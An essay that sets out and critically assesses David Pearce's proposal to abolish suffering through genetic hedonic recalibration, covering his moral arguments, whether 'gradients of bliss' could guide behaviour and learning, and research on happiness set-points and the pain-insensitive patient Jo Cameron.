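# David Pearce's Abolitionist Project and information-sensitive gradients of bliss

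## What does Pearce propose, and why?

The abolitionist project is a programme to end suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology. Its author, the British transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, wants humanity to rewrite the genes that make unpleasant experience possible, in people and eventually in other animals. Under what he calls "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", all feelings would be pleasant but would still vary with what happens, so they could still guide behaviour. A failed exam, for example, would feel worse than a passed one, but it would still feel good.

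Pearce (born 1959) studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford but didn't finish the degree. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. He publishes mainly on his own websites. Pearce's online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), forecast that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove unpleasant experience from the living world over the next thousand years. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), cited here under the name of Pearce's main site, adapts talks he gave at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a conference on happiness. It remains the most orderly statement of his case. *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) collects his writings. Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025)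 is a long interview with William Joy for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary. HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) includes his talks that year at conferences on AI and animals in Berkeley and London, and his answers to viewers of a German television debate. In 2026, according to HedWeb (2026), he debated mysticism with the biologist Rupert Sheldrake and shared a stage with the futurist Anders Sandberg. His central idea has hardly changed since the manifesto, though the tools and timetable he proposes have.

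### The vocabulary

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant. A being's hedonic range runs from the worst to the best it can feel. Pearce schematically represents the range for humans today as −10 to +10. Each person also has a hedonic set-point, a level of well-being around which their mood tends to fluctuate over a lifetime. The hedonic treadmill is the adaptation that tends to bring people back to that level after good or bad events.

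Pearce wants to raise the set-point of the hedonic treadmill while leaving the ups and downs around it in place, which he calls hedonic recalibration. In the 2025 postings on HedWeb, he imagines a civilisation with a range of +70 to +100. That range is wider than ours (30 points against 20), so its inhabitants would feel more contrast than we do, and their worst hour would still be better than our best. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit of pleasantness, but they help distinguish abolishing suffering from adding happiness beyond that, two aims that Pearce tends not to separate. A shift to a range of +1 to +21 would already abolish suffering, so any further increase in happiness needs its own argument.

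### Feasibility and the three routes

In his 2007 talk, Pearce claims that biotechnology can abolish suffering, that doing so is morally urgent whether or not one is a utilitarian, and that it will happen, though more slowly than it should.

Pearce thinks that no improvement in people's circumstances can make them lastingly happier, because the hedonic treadmill returns everyone towards a level of happiness partly set by their genes. The journalist Katherine Power recalls in her 2006 article *The End of Suffering* that the young John Stuart Mill, then depressed, asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and had to answer no. Pearce thinks Mill's instinct was sound. In the talk he goes much further, doubting that people today are on average happier than their hunter-gatherer ancestors. He admits that this is hard to prove without sophisticated brain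 scanning, and instead cites suicide rates, which are a poor guide to how ordinary people feel from day to day.

If changing circumstances will not end suffering, the remaining option is to change the brain. Pearce compares three ways of doing this, ordered from what he considers the least socially plausible to the most.

Wireheading is direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres through implanted electrodes. Pearce grants that it harms nobody else and uses few resources, and he says the stimulation is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. He objects that it gives uniform pleasure whatever happens, which destroys the information that feelings carry. He also argues that it would die out, because wireheads have no wish to raise wirehead children and selection would therefore favour everybody else. He accepts that people in the far future might hand all unpleasant or dull work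 to machines and enjoy unvarying bliss, but he thinks it more prudent to aim for happiness and intelligence together.

Pearce next considers designer drugs that would work differently from today's euphoriants, which set off the brain's own counter-reactions and leave the user worse off. In the manifesto, he cites an accidental discovery from the early 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid. After a few weeks, many of them became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed before, and they did not need ever larger doses to stay that way. A well-designed successor might lift mood for life. But Pearce objects that a whole species would then be medicating itself from birth, which suggests to him that the underlying fault is genetic. He still expects drugs to be useful for fine and reversible adjustments. Thirty years after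 the manifesto, he is gloomier about progress. He tells Joy that almost half of the depressed people who take medication count as treatment-resistant, and that some promising classes of drug have failed.

Pearce prefers genetic change because it requires no lifelong prescription and keeps the variation in feeling that wireheading eliminates. His model is hyperthymia, a lifelong, unusually happy and energetic temperament without mania. Hyperthymic people have good and less good days, respond sensibly to events and, by Pearce's account, tend to be productive. If genes help to produce this temperament, parents could select for those genes or doctors could introduce them, and later generations might add extra copies and raise the set-point far beyond anything now on record. Pearce accepts that people may combine the three methods, and he knows of no fourth. He is doubtful about uploading minds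 into computers, which some transhumanists favour, and it would in any case do nothing for the animals and people already alive.

### The moral argument

In the talk, Pearce addresses several audiences in turn. Classical utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that brings the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, are the easiest to persuade. For them the project is "Bentham plus biotechnology", since it adds genetics to the laws and institutions that Jeremy Bentham, the doctrine's founder, had to work with. Buddhists already put suffering at the centre of their teaching. They may prefer the Eightfold Path to gene editing, but Pearce thinks they would find it hard to object in principle to a technique that works, and he points out that it lets people lose their suffering without giving up their desires. He suggests to believers in a merciful God that it would be odd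 to think God's benevolence is narrower than what humans can imagine.

Most philosophers belong to none of these camps. Many are pluralists, who think that friendship, knowledge, justice and much else have value besides happiness. For them Pearce borrows a line from *Much Ado About Nothing* about the philosopher who cannot bear a toothache patiently. Someone who has just caught a hand in a door does not want to hear about the finer things in life. The pain takes priority over every other project while it lasts, and the sufferer's theory of value makes no difference to that. The pluralist can of course answer that the pain passes and the other values come back. At this point Pearce brings in impartiality, and the argument, in the compressed form he still used in 2025, runs like this:

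1. My agony is bad for me, and I know this directly by having it.
2. Science finds nothing special about me, or about here and now.
3. So agony is bad for any sentient being, anywhere.

Pearce argues that we have a duty to end suffering once biotechnology makes it optional, because leaving it in place is then a choice. Two hundred years ago nobody could do much about most suffering, and he doubts that one can sensibly call suffering then immoral.

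A sceptic about moral facts will reject the first line. He can agree that a hand on a hot stove produces an overwhelming urge to pull it away, but deny that the urge reveals any fact about value. If nothing is bad, impartiality cannot extend the badness of one's own pain to the pain of others. Pearce replies in the talk that agony is intrinsically motivating, but he concedes most of the sceptic's point by granting that the conviction that one *ought* to withdraw the hand does not follow by the rules of formal logic.

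Pearce gives a fuller answer in the manifesto, where he compares value with the colour red as we experience it. Light is not red in itself, and a dreamer can see red with eyes shut, so redness belongs to certain states of the brain. But brains are part of the world, so it is an objective fact that someone is experiencing red, and a report of it can be true or false. Pearce holds that value and disvalue are qualities of experience in the same way. He then raises an objection himself: Hitler found persecution valuable, so the theory seems to make persecution valuable. He replies that nobody perceives the outside world directly, because each brain runs a simulation. On this view, Hitler's mistake was one of knowledge. He was fighting hateful phantoms in his own simulation, with catastrophic results for real people outside it. Pearce concedes that the argument fails if Hitler did perceive his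 victims directly. The argument therefore depends heavily on a disputed theory of perception. Even if that theory holds, it does not address another objection Pearce lists, that people's valuing something does not show that they ought to value it. In the interview with Joy, he restates his conclusion more boldly, saying that alien life might conceivably see colours the other way round but could not evolve to find agony good, because disvalue is a feature of reality itself.

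The second line of the argument also has a problem, and seeing it doesn't require scepticism. An egoist can accept that agony is bad for whoever has it and still conclude that each person has a reason to end only their own. Physics gives no person special status, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to help a stranger. The impartiality has to come from ethics, where most people already accept some of it, and Pearce's appeal to science adds less than he supposes.

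The manifesto also has a more modest argument for readers unmoved by any of this. People spend much of their lives trying to be happy, mostly by indirect means whose benefits fade because of the hedonic treadmill. Changing the brain would give them the happiness they already want. This argument requires no moral facts, only the observation that people want happiness, which Pearce offers as a rule of thumb. But it also justifies much less. It gives people a reason to raise their own hedonic set-point, and perhaps their children's, but no reason to care about the suffering of others such as a starving gazelle.

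The toothache example shows how urgent extreme pain is, but the project would also abolish boredom and mild disappointment, which nobody experiences as an emergency. Bostrom, whom Power interviewed, makes a more defensible argument that one need not think all suffering is bad to see that a huge amount of it is unnecessary and undeserved. That is a strong case for greatly reducing suffering, but abolishing it entirely needs a further argument. Pearce often relies on the charge of status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever already exists. In FARSIGHT's *The Painless Future*, an interview for a futures magazine, he imagines that we meet an alien civilisation that has replaced suffering with gradients of bliss. Presumably we would not urge its members to bring suffering back. But a critic can reply, as Pearce had conceded in 1995, that we are deciding how to go on from our present condition,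 not from one in which suffering is already gone.

### Why a negative utilitarian talks about bliss

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he holds that reducing suffering comes before increasing happiness. A negative utilitarian seems to have no reason to care whether our descendants live at +1 or at +100. The doctrine also seems to recommend ending all life, since the dead do not suffer. In his manifesto, Pearce accepts that it would require this if it were possible and the only way to end suffering, but he disclaims any such plan. He tells Joy that he worries about discussing the doctrine at all, because it distracts people from the project.

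Pearce justifies aiming for bliss by saying that a negative utilitarian wants to remove even the faintest regret that life might have been better, and that only a wonderful life leaves no room for such regret. But a mildly contented creature that was incapable of regret would also meet this requirement. "Lexical" negative utilitarianism, a label Pearce says he picked up from Wikipedia, provides a better reason. On this view, happiness breaks the tie between outcomes with equal suffering, so a blissful universe is better than an empty one because neither contains any suffering. However, Pearce also says in the same answer that preventing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters ethically, which would mean that happiness can't make the blissful universe better.

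His practical reasons are easier to accept. Pearce argues in the manifesto that the surest way to eliminate unpleasant states is to saturate the mind with pleasant ones, so classical and negative utilitarians end up wanting the same programme. (They may disagree later, since classical utilitarians could be obliged to turn everything into utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible.) Bliss is also better for advocacy. Pearce writes on HedWeb in 2026 that talk of suffering loses most of an audience, and that talk of "ending suffering" alarms people who worry about human extinction. Talking about gradients of bliss makes it clear that he wants paradise rather than extinction.

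Pearce makes a different offer to people who are not utilitarians of any kind. Recalibration can leave the ranking of what a person likes and values largely as it was. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can go on doing so and enjoy both far more. FARSIGHT reports that his favourite way to explain this is to ask people to imagine waking tomorrow in an extraordinarily good mood, with their values and relationships intact. Nobody has to accept another person's utopia. The offer is attractive and, as far as it goes, sincere, but Pearce hopes for much more. In the talk he says he would rather see our preferences radically changed, because evolution has left us with too many that harm others, such as the appetite for status. In 2025 he called the good-mood version the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and said that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". A cautious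 listener may fairly wonder which of the two programmes he is proposing. The modest one does not logically require the radical one, and it needs its own justification.

### The prediction, and the other animals

Pearce wants all this to happen and also expects it to. The festival HowTheLightGetsIn titled its page about him *I predict we will abolish suffering throughout the living world*. His main reason is that parents will soon choose their children's genes and will mostly choose happy children, though he says this argument is not rigorous. In the manifesto, he predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would be a precisely dateable event, probably in some obscure sea creature a few centuries in the future. In 2025 he still thought that suffering would last several more centuries. A year later he asked whether AI could shorten that to decades by finding the right combinations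 of genes, and answered that the political obstacles now looked larger than the technical ones.

The project covers every being that can suffer, which is why it includes the sea creature. Pearce argues that a pig has much the same capacity for suffering as a human toddler and deserves the same concern, and that preferring our own species is a bias like the one that once made slavery seem natural. His plan relies very little on people becoming more moral. He observes that most shoppers will choose free-range eggs if battery eggs are a penny cheaper, but far fewer will if the difference is twenty pence, so he wants the humane choice to cost almost nothing extra. Meat grown from cells would do this for farming. In 2007 he expected it within a few decades, and by 2025 he found its arrival in the shops "painfully slow". Wild animals are a much harder case, as most of them die young from hunger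 or predation. Pearce would genetically alter predators to eat plants, but he recognises that this alone would let herbivores multiply until they starved, causing more suffering than it prevented. He therefore combines it with contraception for whole populations and with gene drives, engineered sequences that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring and can spread a trait through a wild species even if it makes survival less likely. In his online talk *Paradise-Engineering, Reprogramming the Biosphere*, Pearce describes the level of suffering in nature as an "adjustable parameter". He would begin with a trial in enclosed, predator-free ecosystems, which he told Joy are still wholly theoretical.

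## How could a mind learn and strive if nothing felt bad?

People and animals whose lives were pleasant throughout would still have to avoid fire, find food and learn from their mistakes. At present, unpleasant feelings prompt much of this behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert compares emotion to a compass that guides our actions. A compass "perpetually stuck on north is worthless", he says, so anyone offered a pill for permanent happiness should run from it. Pearce replies in *Life in the Far North*, an essay on BLTC, one of his websites. He agrees that a stuck compass is useless, but he thinks permanent happiness can still vary in degree. In 2025 he wrote on HedWeb that "uniform and unvarying happiness" impedes learning, but that even extreme happiness does no harm if it varies.

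### Differences in feeling

On Pearce's account, differences in feeling guide behaviour. A person picks the option that feels best, whether the options all lie above hedonic zero, all below it or on both sides. Pearce quotes much the same idea from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Hume suggests that animals could have lived in constant enjoyment, feeling thirst or hunger only as "a diminution of pleasure" that sent them to look for water or food.

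Pearce often borrows a definition of information as a "difference that makes a difference". Someone who feels +100 whether their hand is in warm water or in a fire learns nothing from the feeling. If the fire lowers the feeling to +70, they can tell the two apart.

This is why wireheading fails as a design, apart from Pearce's point that it would die out. In *The Fate of the Meat World*, the slides for a talk, Pearce describes the wirehead's condition as "uniform motivated bliss". The wirehead badly wants the current to stay on, but nothing else he does changes how he feels, so his feelings give him no reason to eat or to prefer a true belief to a false one.

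Pearce uses humour to illustrate the contrast. In 1998, neuroscientists at the University of California found a small region of the brain where electrical stimulation made a patient laugh and find everything funny. A person in that state can't tell a good joke from a bad one. A society could instead heighten everybody's sense of humour while leaving some things funnier than others. Its members would still prefer wit to slapstick, even if their most serious concerns amused them more than our best comedy amuses us.

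Some people already seem to live entirely below hedonic zero. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread on an online forum, Pearce points out that his critics usually accept that a minority of depressed people know only degrees of misery. Such people still find some days less terrible than others, and Pearce sees no reason why another mind could not function entirely above zero. The comparison shows that a mind can guide its actions without pleasure, but pain may do something that pleasure cannot, so it doesn't quite show that a mind can manage without pain.

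### A worked example

Suppose someone can get home from work by walking for two hours in freezing rain, taking a crowded bus, or getting a one-hour lift from a friend. The table shows how an hour of each would feel on a schematic version of today's range and on two ranges Pearce has mentioned for the future.

| Way home | −10 to +10 (today) | +70 to +100 | +90 to +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the rain | −8 | 73 | 91 |
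| Crowded bus | +1 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Friend's lift | +6 | 94 | 98 |

The middle column comes from the formula y = 85 + 1.5x, where x is today's feeling and y is the new one. The midpoint moves from 0 to 85, and every gap grows by half. The lift still ranks above the bus, and the bus above the walk. The gaps also keep their relative sizes, since the step from walk to bus is 1.8 times the step from bus to lift in both columns. Anyone who chose by comparing hours would therefore make the same choices as before.

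For the range of +90 to +100, the formula is y = 95 + 0.5x, which keeps the same order but halves today's gaps. If a person's mood drifts by two or three points for reasons unrelated to travel, they can easily notice a gap of 5 points between the bus and the lift but could easily miss one of 2.5. A mind with a narrow range would therefore need steadier or more finely graded feelings to learn as well as we do.

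In the forum thread, Pearce says he usually uses the wider range, +70 to +100, to forestall critics who think a posthuman heaven must be less varied than life today, and that it isn't a prediction. He lists the steepness of future hedonic gradients among the unknowns. So the argument establishes that a blissful mind could in principle guide its actions as well as our minds do. Whether a particular blissful mind would do so depends on how much and how reliably its feelings vary.

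### Where the level matters

The example so far compares one hour with another, but recalibration can reverse a preference when someone adds up the hours. The walk takes two hours at −8, for a total of −16, which is worse than one hour at +6 in the friend's car. After recalibration, the walk totals 146 (two hours at 73) and the lift 94. A mind that added up pleasure would walk home through the rain because the walk takes longer.

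The mistake is to leave out the hour the passenger saves. That hour also falls on the new range, at 70 or more, so her two hours total at least 164, which restores the original order. The same holds whenever all the options cover the same number of hours, N. Each option's new total is 85N plus 1.5 times its old total, and since 85N is the same for every option, it cannot affect the choice.

The level does matter when a choice affects how long someone lives. Take a person whose ordinary hours feel like +1 and who can have one thrilling hour at +6, at some risk of dying. The thrill would add 5 points, and death would take away 1 point for each hour she had left. After recalibration, the thrill would add 7.5 points, but death would take away 86.5 for each remaining hour. If she maximises total pleasure and counts death as zero, the greatest risk worth taking is nearly sixty times smaller than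 before. Happy people don't calculate like this, but the result fits Pearce's claim in the BLTC essay that richer well-being heightens "the urge to self-preservation". It also suggests that such people might become too timid to attempt anything dangerous and worthwhile, a drawback he says less about. In the forum thread he says only that extreme lovers of life may take more risks in some ways while guarding against them in others.

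### Could an alarm feel good?

Choosing a way home is an easier case than responding to an injury because nothing forces a quick decision. Pearce's moral argument relies on the fact that agony pushes everything else aside, but this also makes agony a good alarm. A drop from 90 to 72 would have to command attention in the same way, yet people might not hurry to end a state that still felt better than the best moment of anyone's life today.

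People who have lost the sense of pain can destroy their own bodies without knowing it. According to Christianity Today, the missionary surgeon Paul Brand concluded from his work with patients in India that most of the damage in leprosy, including open ulcers, blindness and missing fingers and toes, comes from a loss of sensation.

Brand also tried to build a substitute for pain. He and the writer Philip Yancey recount in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993) that his team fitted patients with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light. Patients noticed the warning but carried on with what they were doing. The team then tried electric shocks, but patients switched them off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock.

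The failure of a sound or a light doesn't show that a warning has to hurt. These signals barely changed how the patients felt, so they should have failed on Pearce's theory too. He proposes a large fall in hedonic tone, which nobody has tested. The injured person would compare a hedonic tone of 72 with the 90 she enjoyed a moment ago, not with our own lower range.

Pearce calls such a dip in well-being a functional analogue of pain, because it does what pain does, such as making one withdraw a hand, without feeling bad. In his 2007 talk on HedWeb, he extends the idea to anxiety, guilt and even depression. He suggests that some feelings, such as jealousy, could go without being replaced. In the interview *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (Pearce, 2019), he says that dips in well-being could also replace disappointment.

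Pearce's slides compare the analogue of physical pain with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report pain but don't seem to mind it. How to describe such cases is unsettled, and the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities lists several possibilities: the sensation may have changed, or people may no longer dislike it, or they may dislike it but not want to avoid it, or they may just attend to it less. Pearce needs the dislike to disappear while the desire to avoid injury remains. Asymbolia is weak support for that combination, because people who have it often do little to protect themselves.

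Pearce also uses a more familiar comparison, lovemaking, in an interview with the technology site io9 and again in 2026 on HedWeb, where he described "peaks and dips" in an experience that is pleasurable throughout. Lovers notice the dips and adjust, and neither has to suffer for the other to learn what works. The comparison illustrates well how degrees of pleasure can guide behavior, but not how they could serve as an alarm. If one of the lovers gets a cramp or smells smoke today, pain or fear interrupts them, and Pearce's future lovers would feel neither.

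Still, urgency and unpleasantness are not obviously the same thing. People falling in love or reaching the last chapter of a thriller can feel an overwhelming pull and enjoy it. A burned hand might similarly produce an irresistible wish to cool it. The designer would then have to make sure that the pleasure of cooling never outweighed the loss of well-being from the burn, or people would burn themselves for the relief. Injuries that heal slowly pose a further problem. A broken ankle needs rest for weeks, so the dip in well-being would have to outlast the emergency and return whenever the patient put weight on the foot.

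The scale of −10 to +10 also makes the problem look easier than it may be, because it places the worst agony no further from neutral than the greatest joy. Many people would say that torture is far worse than the best pleasure is good, and would want a scale more like −100 to +10. Squeezing that scale into +70 to +100 preserves the relative depth of agony, but it shrinks the gap between the bus and the lift from 5 points to about 1.4. The worse the agony the scale has to include, the less room it leaves for everyday distinctions. Pearce could widen the range, or give up strict proportion and reserve the lowest part of the range for emergencies, but either would be a new design and not just an upward shift of the whole scale.

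Natural pain is also an imperfect standard for any replacement to match. An article from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) notes that our bodies evolved among different dangers from modern ones such as electricity and nail guns, and often give no warning until too late. It proposes the opposite of Pearce's remedy, technology that would inflict "smart pain" at signs of modern danger. Both proposals assume that people could design a better alarm than the one evolution left them, but they differ on whether it must hurt.

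### Handing the work to machines

Pearce also proposes that machines could protect the body if dips in bliss could not. He told io9 that sensors and smart prostheses could pull a hand away from a hot stove before any injury occurred. The wearer would feel nothing unpleasant and would not have to decide anything. They would presumably also have a manual override, so as not to feel they had lost control of their body.

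Some systems can detect damage without suffering. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to a harmful stimulus. Pearce gives the example of a silicon robot that avoids corrosive acid without agony. In the forum thread, he says that proving the "raw feels" of suffering computationally indispensable would be a revolutionary discovery in computer science. He refers to the Church–Turing thesis, the idea that a standard computer, whatever it is made of, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If avoiding harm is such a procedure, a machine can do it without feeling anything.

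But in the same reply Pearce says that the unity of conscious experience is not a step-by-step procedure, and that it is often hugely useful to biological minds. He therefore thinks that consciousness serves functions in animals that no ordinary program can copy. If so, the example of robots alone can't rule out that unpleasant experience serves some of these functions too. His slides list it as an unsolved mystery that organic robots like us sometimes suffer when silicon ones do not. The robot example shows that a system can avoid acid without pain, but unusually happy people who manage their lives well are better evidence about human minds, and Pearce relies on them in the end.

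Reflexes are also the simplest part of what pain does. A prosthesis can pull back a hand, but a person still has to decide whether to rest an injured back or leave a dangerous job. The override matters here too, because Brand's patients used theirs when they most needed the warning. Machines could also make these decisions, leaving people to the unvarying bliss that Pearce allows for in the far future. "You need a compass only until you reach your destination", he writes in the BLTC essay. In 2026 he called this option more radical than the hedonic uplift he explores. It would also give up the aim of this part of his case, which is that people should still learn from their feelings.

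### Striving without suffering

A participant in the forum thread objected that any attempt to gain something risks a loss, that loss implies suffering, and that a world without suffering would therefore have to give up on gain. Pearce replied that he would love to beat his chess program but always loses, and that losing never makes him suffer. He added that two "invincibly happy" players could compete with each other and both improve. The objection is wrong that loss implies suffering, since to lose is only to end up worse off than one might have been. But chess against a computer is an easy test, because nothing else in his life depends on the result.

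To explain how a contented person could still be driven, Pearce cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "liking" from "wanting". Pearce associates liking mainly with the brain's opioid system and wanting with dopamine, and one can be strong when the other is weak. A person could thus be very happy and very ambitious at once. Engineers who raised only liking, however, would produce serene people with few desires. Pearce says he would not find such a world appalling, but he recognises that its people would be lotus-eaters. His programme therefore has to preserve wanting as well as raise hedonic tone.

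In the 2019 interview, he also describes the risk of a civilisation getting stuck in a "local maximum", where life is wonderful but could have been sublime. Every small change feels like a step down, so nobody makes the larger change that would lead to something better. His 2007 talk contains the partial answer that happier people tend to explore more and find more things rewarding, which makes getting stuck less likely.

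### What happier people do, and how well they judge

Pearce first says that guidance depends only on differences in feeling, not on the overall level. He then says that a higher level improves guidance, because good mood strengthens motivation while long periods of low mood lead to helplessness. In the forum thread he remarks that it is chronic depressives who "often suffer from a broken compass". Both claims can be true, since mood may affect how well a person responds to the differences. But if it does, it is an open question whether more happiness always helps.

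In *The Optimum Level of Well-Being*, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas (2007) compared people's reported happiness with how their lives were going, using large surveys and studies that followed the same people over years. The happiest people did best in close relationships and voluntary work, while those slightly less happy did best in income and education. This doesn't prove that great happiness holds anyone back at work, as people who are content with their lives may just care less about promotion. But it is evidence against a simple rule that happier people achieve more of everything. The findings provide little evidence about a range of +70 to +100, because even the happiest people in these surveys could still feel bad.

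A separate worry is that a mind that never felt bad might judge things less accurately. According to the theory of depressive realism, mildly depressed people see some things more accurately than cheerful people do. The theory goes back to an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over it. The experimenters had set the actual degree of control in advance. Depressed students judged it fairly accurately, whereas the others tended to overestimate it when the light came on often or won them money.

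Pearce takes depressive realism seriously enough to want functional analogues of it in a happier world, but he may not need them. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues ran a version of the same task with online workers and undergraduates, after registering their plans in advance. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either illusions of control or overconfidence. This weakens the case for keeping low mood as an aid to clear thinking, but it does not show that people far happier than the participants would judge well.

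Mania gives the best reason to doubt that gradients of bliss would be enough for good judgement. In his 2007 talk, Pearce describes mania as a state of uncontrolled excitement and grandiosity in which people lose critical insight, and he distinguishes it from hyperthymia. He usually says that manic people find everything indiscriminately wonderful, which would mean their feelings can't guide their choices. That explanation is incomplete, because a manic man who spends his savings on one absurd business and ignores another strongly prefers one to the other. His feelings vary with what happens, but in the wrong way. Good judgement therefore requires feelings that not only vary but also track what is actually better or worse.

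Pearce accepts that hyperthymic people have "proverbially rose-tinted spectacles", and he wants exhaustive research into their biases before anyone tries to create a society of them. In the forum thread, he adds that prudence requires keeping the analogues of depressive realism "at least in our intelligent machines", since people can correct a bias they know about. But people would still have to decide whether to act on the machines' gloomier assessments, and Brand's patients did not always act on warning lights they understood.

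## Can hedonic set-points be raised, and would people raise them?

Nobody has yet raised a person's hedonic set-point by changing their genes. Pearce is confident that biotechnology can do it and that nothing else will. He relies on two ideas from the psychology of happiness, which he often treats as one when he talks of "recalibrating the hedonic treadmill".

### The treadmill and the set-point

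The hedonic treadmill is the process by which people adapt to events, and the set-point is the level of happiness they return to. Luhmann and Intelisano explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018) that classical theorists take this level to be mainly inherited. One can accept that people adapt and still doubt that genes fix the level they return to. The blogger reductholism points out in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* that adaptation is Pearce's reason for thinking that social reform can't make people lastingly happier, while inheritance is his reason for turning to genes.

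The best-known evidence that well-being is partly inherited comes from Lykken and Tellegen's *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996). They gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a closer match in well-being between identical twins points to genetic influence. Genetic variation accounted for 44 to 52% of the differences in well-being, while income, education, social status, marriage and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3%. Because any single answer also reflects passing mood, they retested smaller groups after 4.5 and 10 years to isolate the stable part of well-being, and estimated that its heritability approaches 80%.

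Ten years later, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, kept the idea of adaptation but revised much of the theory. Most people are mildly happy most of the time, so the baseline they return to is above neutral. That baseline can also change. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people had changed significantly between the first five years and the last five. About 9% had moved by two standard deviations or more, roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top or bottom 2%. Adaptation also depended on the event. The lift from marriage soon faded on average, but widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their former satisfaction, and people who divorced or lost their jobs showed lasting changes. Headey (2013), in *Set-Point Theory May Now Need Replacing*, used the same German survey to argue that life goals, religious practice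 and choice of activities can raise or lower well-being long term.

One of the revisions helps Pearce's case, because an Australian survey found that people's levels of unpleasant emotion were considerably more stable over the years than their levels of pleasant emotion. The part of emotional life he wants to remove therefore looks the most like a fixed trait. Also, much of the German evidence concerns life satisfaction, a judgement about how one's life is going, and a person can become more satisfied without feeling better from hour to hour.

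### Do people recover from paralysis?

In the 2007 talk on HedWeb, Pearce supports his view of the treadmill by claiming that six months after an accident that causes quadriplegia, people are typically neither more nor less unhappy than before. Psychologists long drew a similar conclusion from a 1978 study of lottery winners and people with paraplegia. But when Diener and colleagues reanalyzed its data, they found that the injured group was less happy than the comparison group by about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call a large difference. The study also could not show recovery, because it had not measured anyone's happiness before the accident.

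Richard Lucas later used two national surveys that had followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those certified as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their own earlier satisfaction, and he found very little adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more adaptation. They estimate that people regain about 30 to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is, which still leaves half or more of it. Pearce's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement, though most disabled people are not miserable.

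The correction weakens Pearce's case against social reform. If disability and unemployment make people less happy for years, preventing them should leave people lastingly happier than they would otherwise be. Differences between countries suggest the same. Diener and colleagues cite an analysis in which nine objective conditions, including income, life expectancy and political stability, accounted for 85% of the variation in national well-being. A more modest version of his claim is still defensible, because no known social arrangement has made people incapable of suffering.

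### Why heritability doesn't settle it

A heritability figure describes the differences among people in one population under the conditions of their time. It does not measure how much a change in those conditions could affect everyone. Height is strongly heritable, yet Germans born in recent decades are considerably taller than those born earlier. *Genetic data in the German Socio-Economic Panel Innovation Sample* used people's DNA to test whether genetic change explained the increase and found that it did not. The results point to better living conditions as the cause. Happiness could likewise rise across a whole society while its heritability stayed at 80%.

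A hedonic set-point could resist ordinary changes and still yield to genetic ones, just as a thermostat can hold a room steady when someone opens a window and still respond when someone turns the dial. Reductholism argues that these two requirements create a tension in Pearce's position, but his difficulty is empirical. Ordinary changes do affect human happiness, so altering genes is one of several ways to change it.

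### People who rarely feel bad

Pearce's main living model is the hyperthymic person, whom he describes as exceedingly happy, productive and in no way manic, but he offers little evidence for this description. The psychiatrist Hagop Akiskal, who did much to define the temperament, placed it on the bipolar spectrum and listed overconfidence and impulsiveness among its traits, along with cheerfulness. In his 2026 postings on HedWeb, Pearce says that a few extreme hyperthymics have come forward, and he hopes researchers will sequence their genomes and those of their close relatives. This sequencing would be worth doing, but people who volunteer as examples of a happy life may not be typical of hyperthymics.

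Researchers know much more about Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Pearce also mentions. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues described her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (2019). At 66 she had hand surgery that is normally painful afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after the nerve block wore off. Surgeons had earlier replaced a badly worn hip that had never hurt her. When she ate Scotch bonnet chillies, she felt only a "pleasant glow". She was cheerful and optimistic, scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

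She had also accidentally cut and burned herself throughout her life, and often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed the injury. She frequently forgot words mid-sentence and where she had put her keys.

Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic changes. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average of four comparison subjects. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is partly insensitive to pain.

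In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues then made the same deletion in human kidney cells, which cut the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. They also compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. More than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold in activity, and BDNF, a gene linked to mood, was ten times as active in Cameron's cells. This is a plausible lead, but gene activity in skin may not match activity in the brain, and one person will differ from four others in many ways unrelated to her mood.

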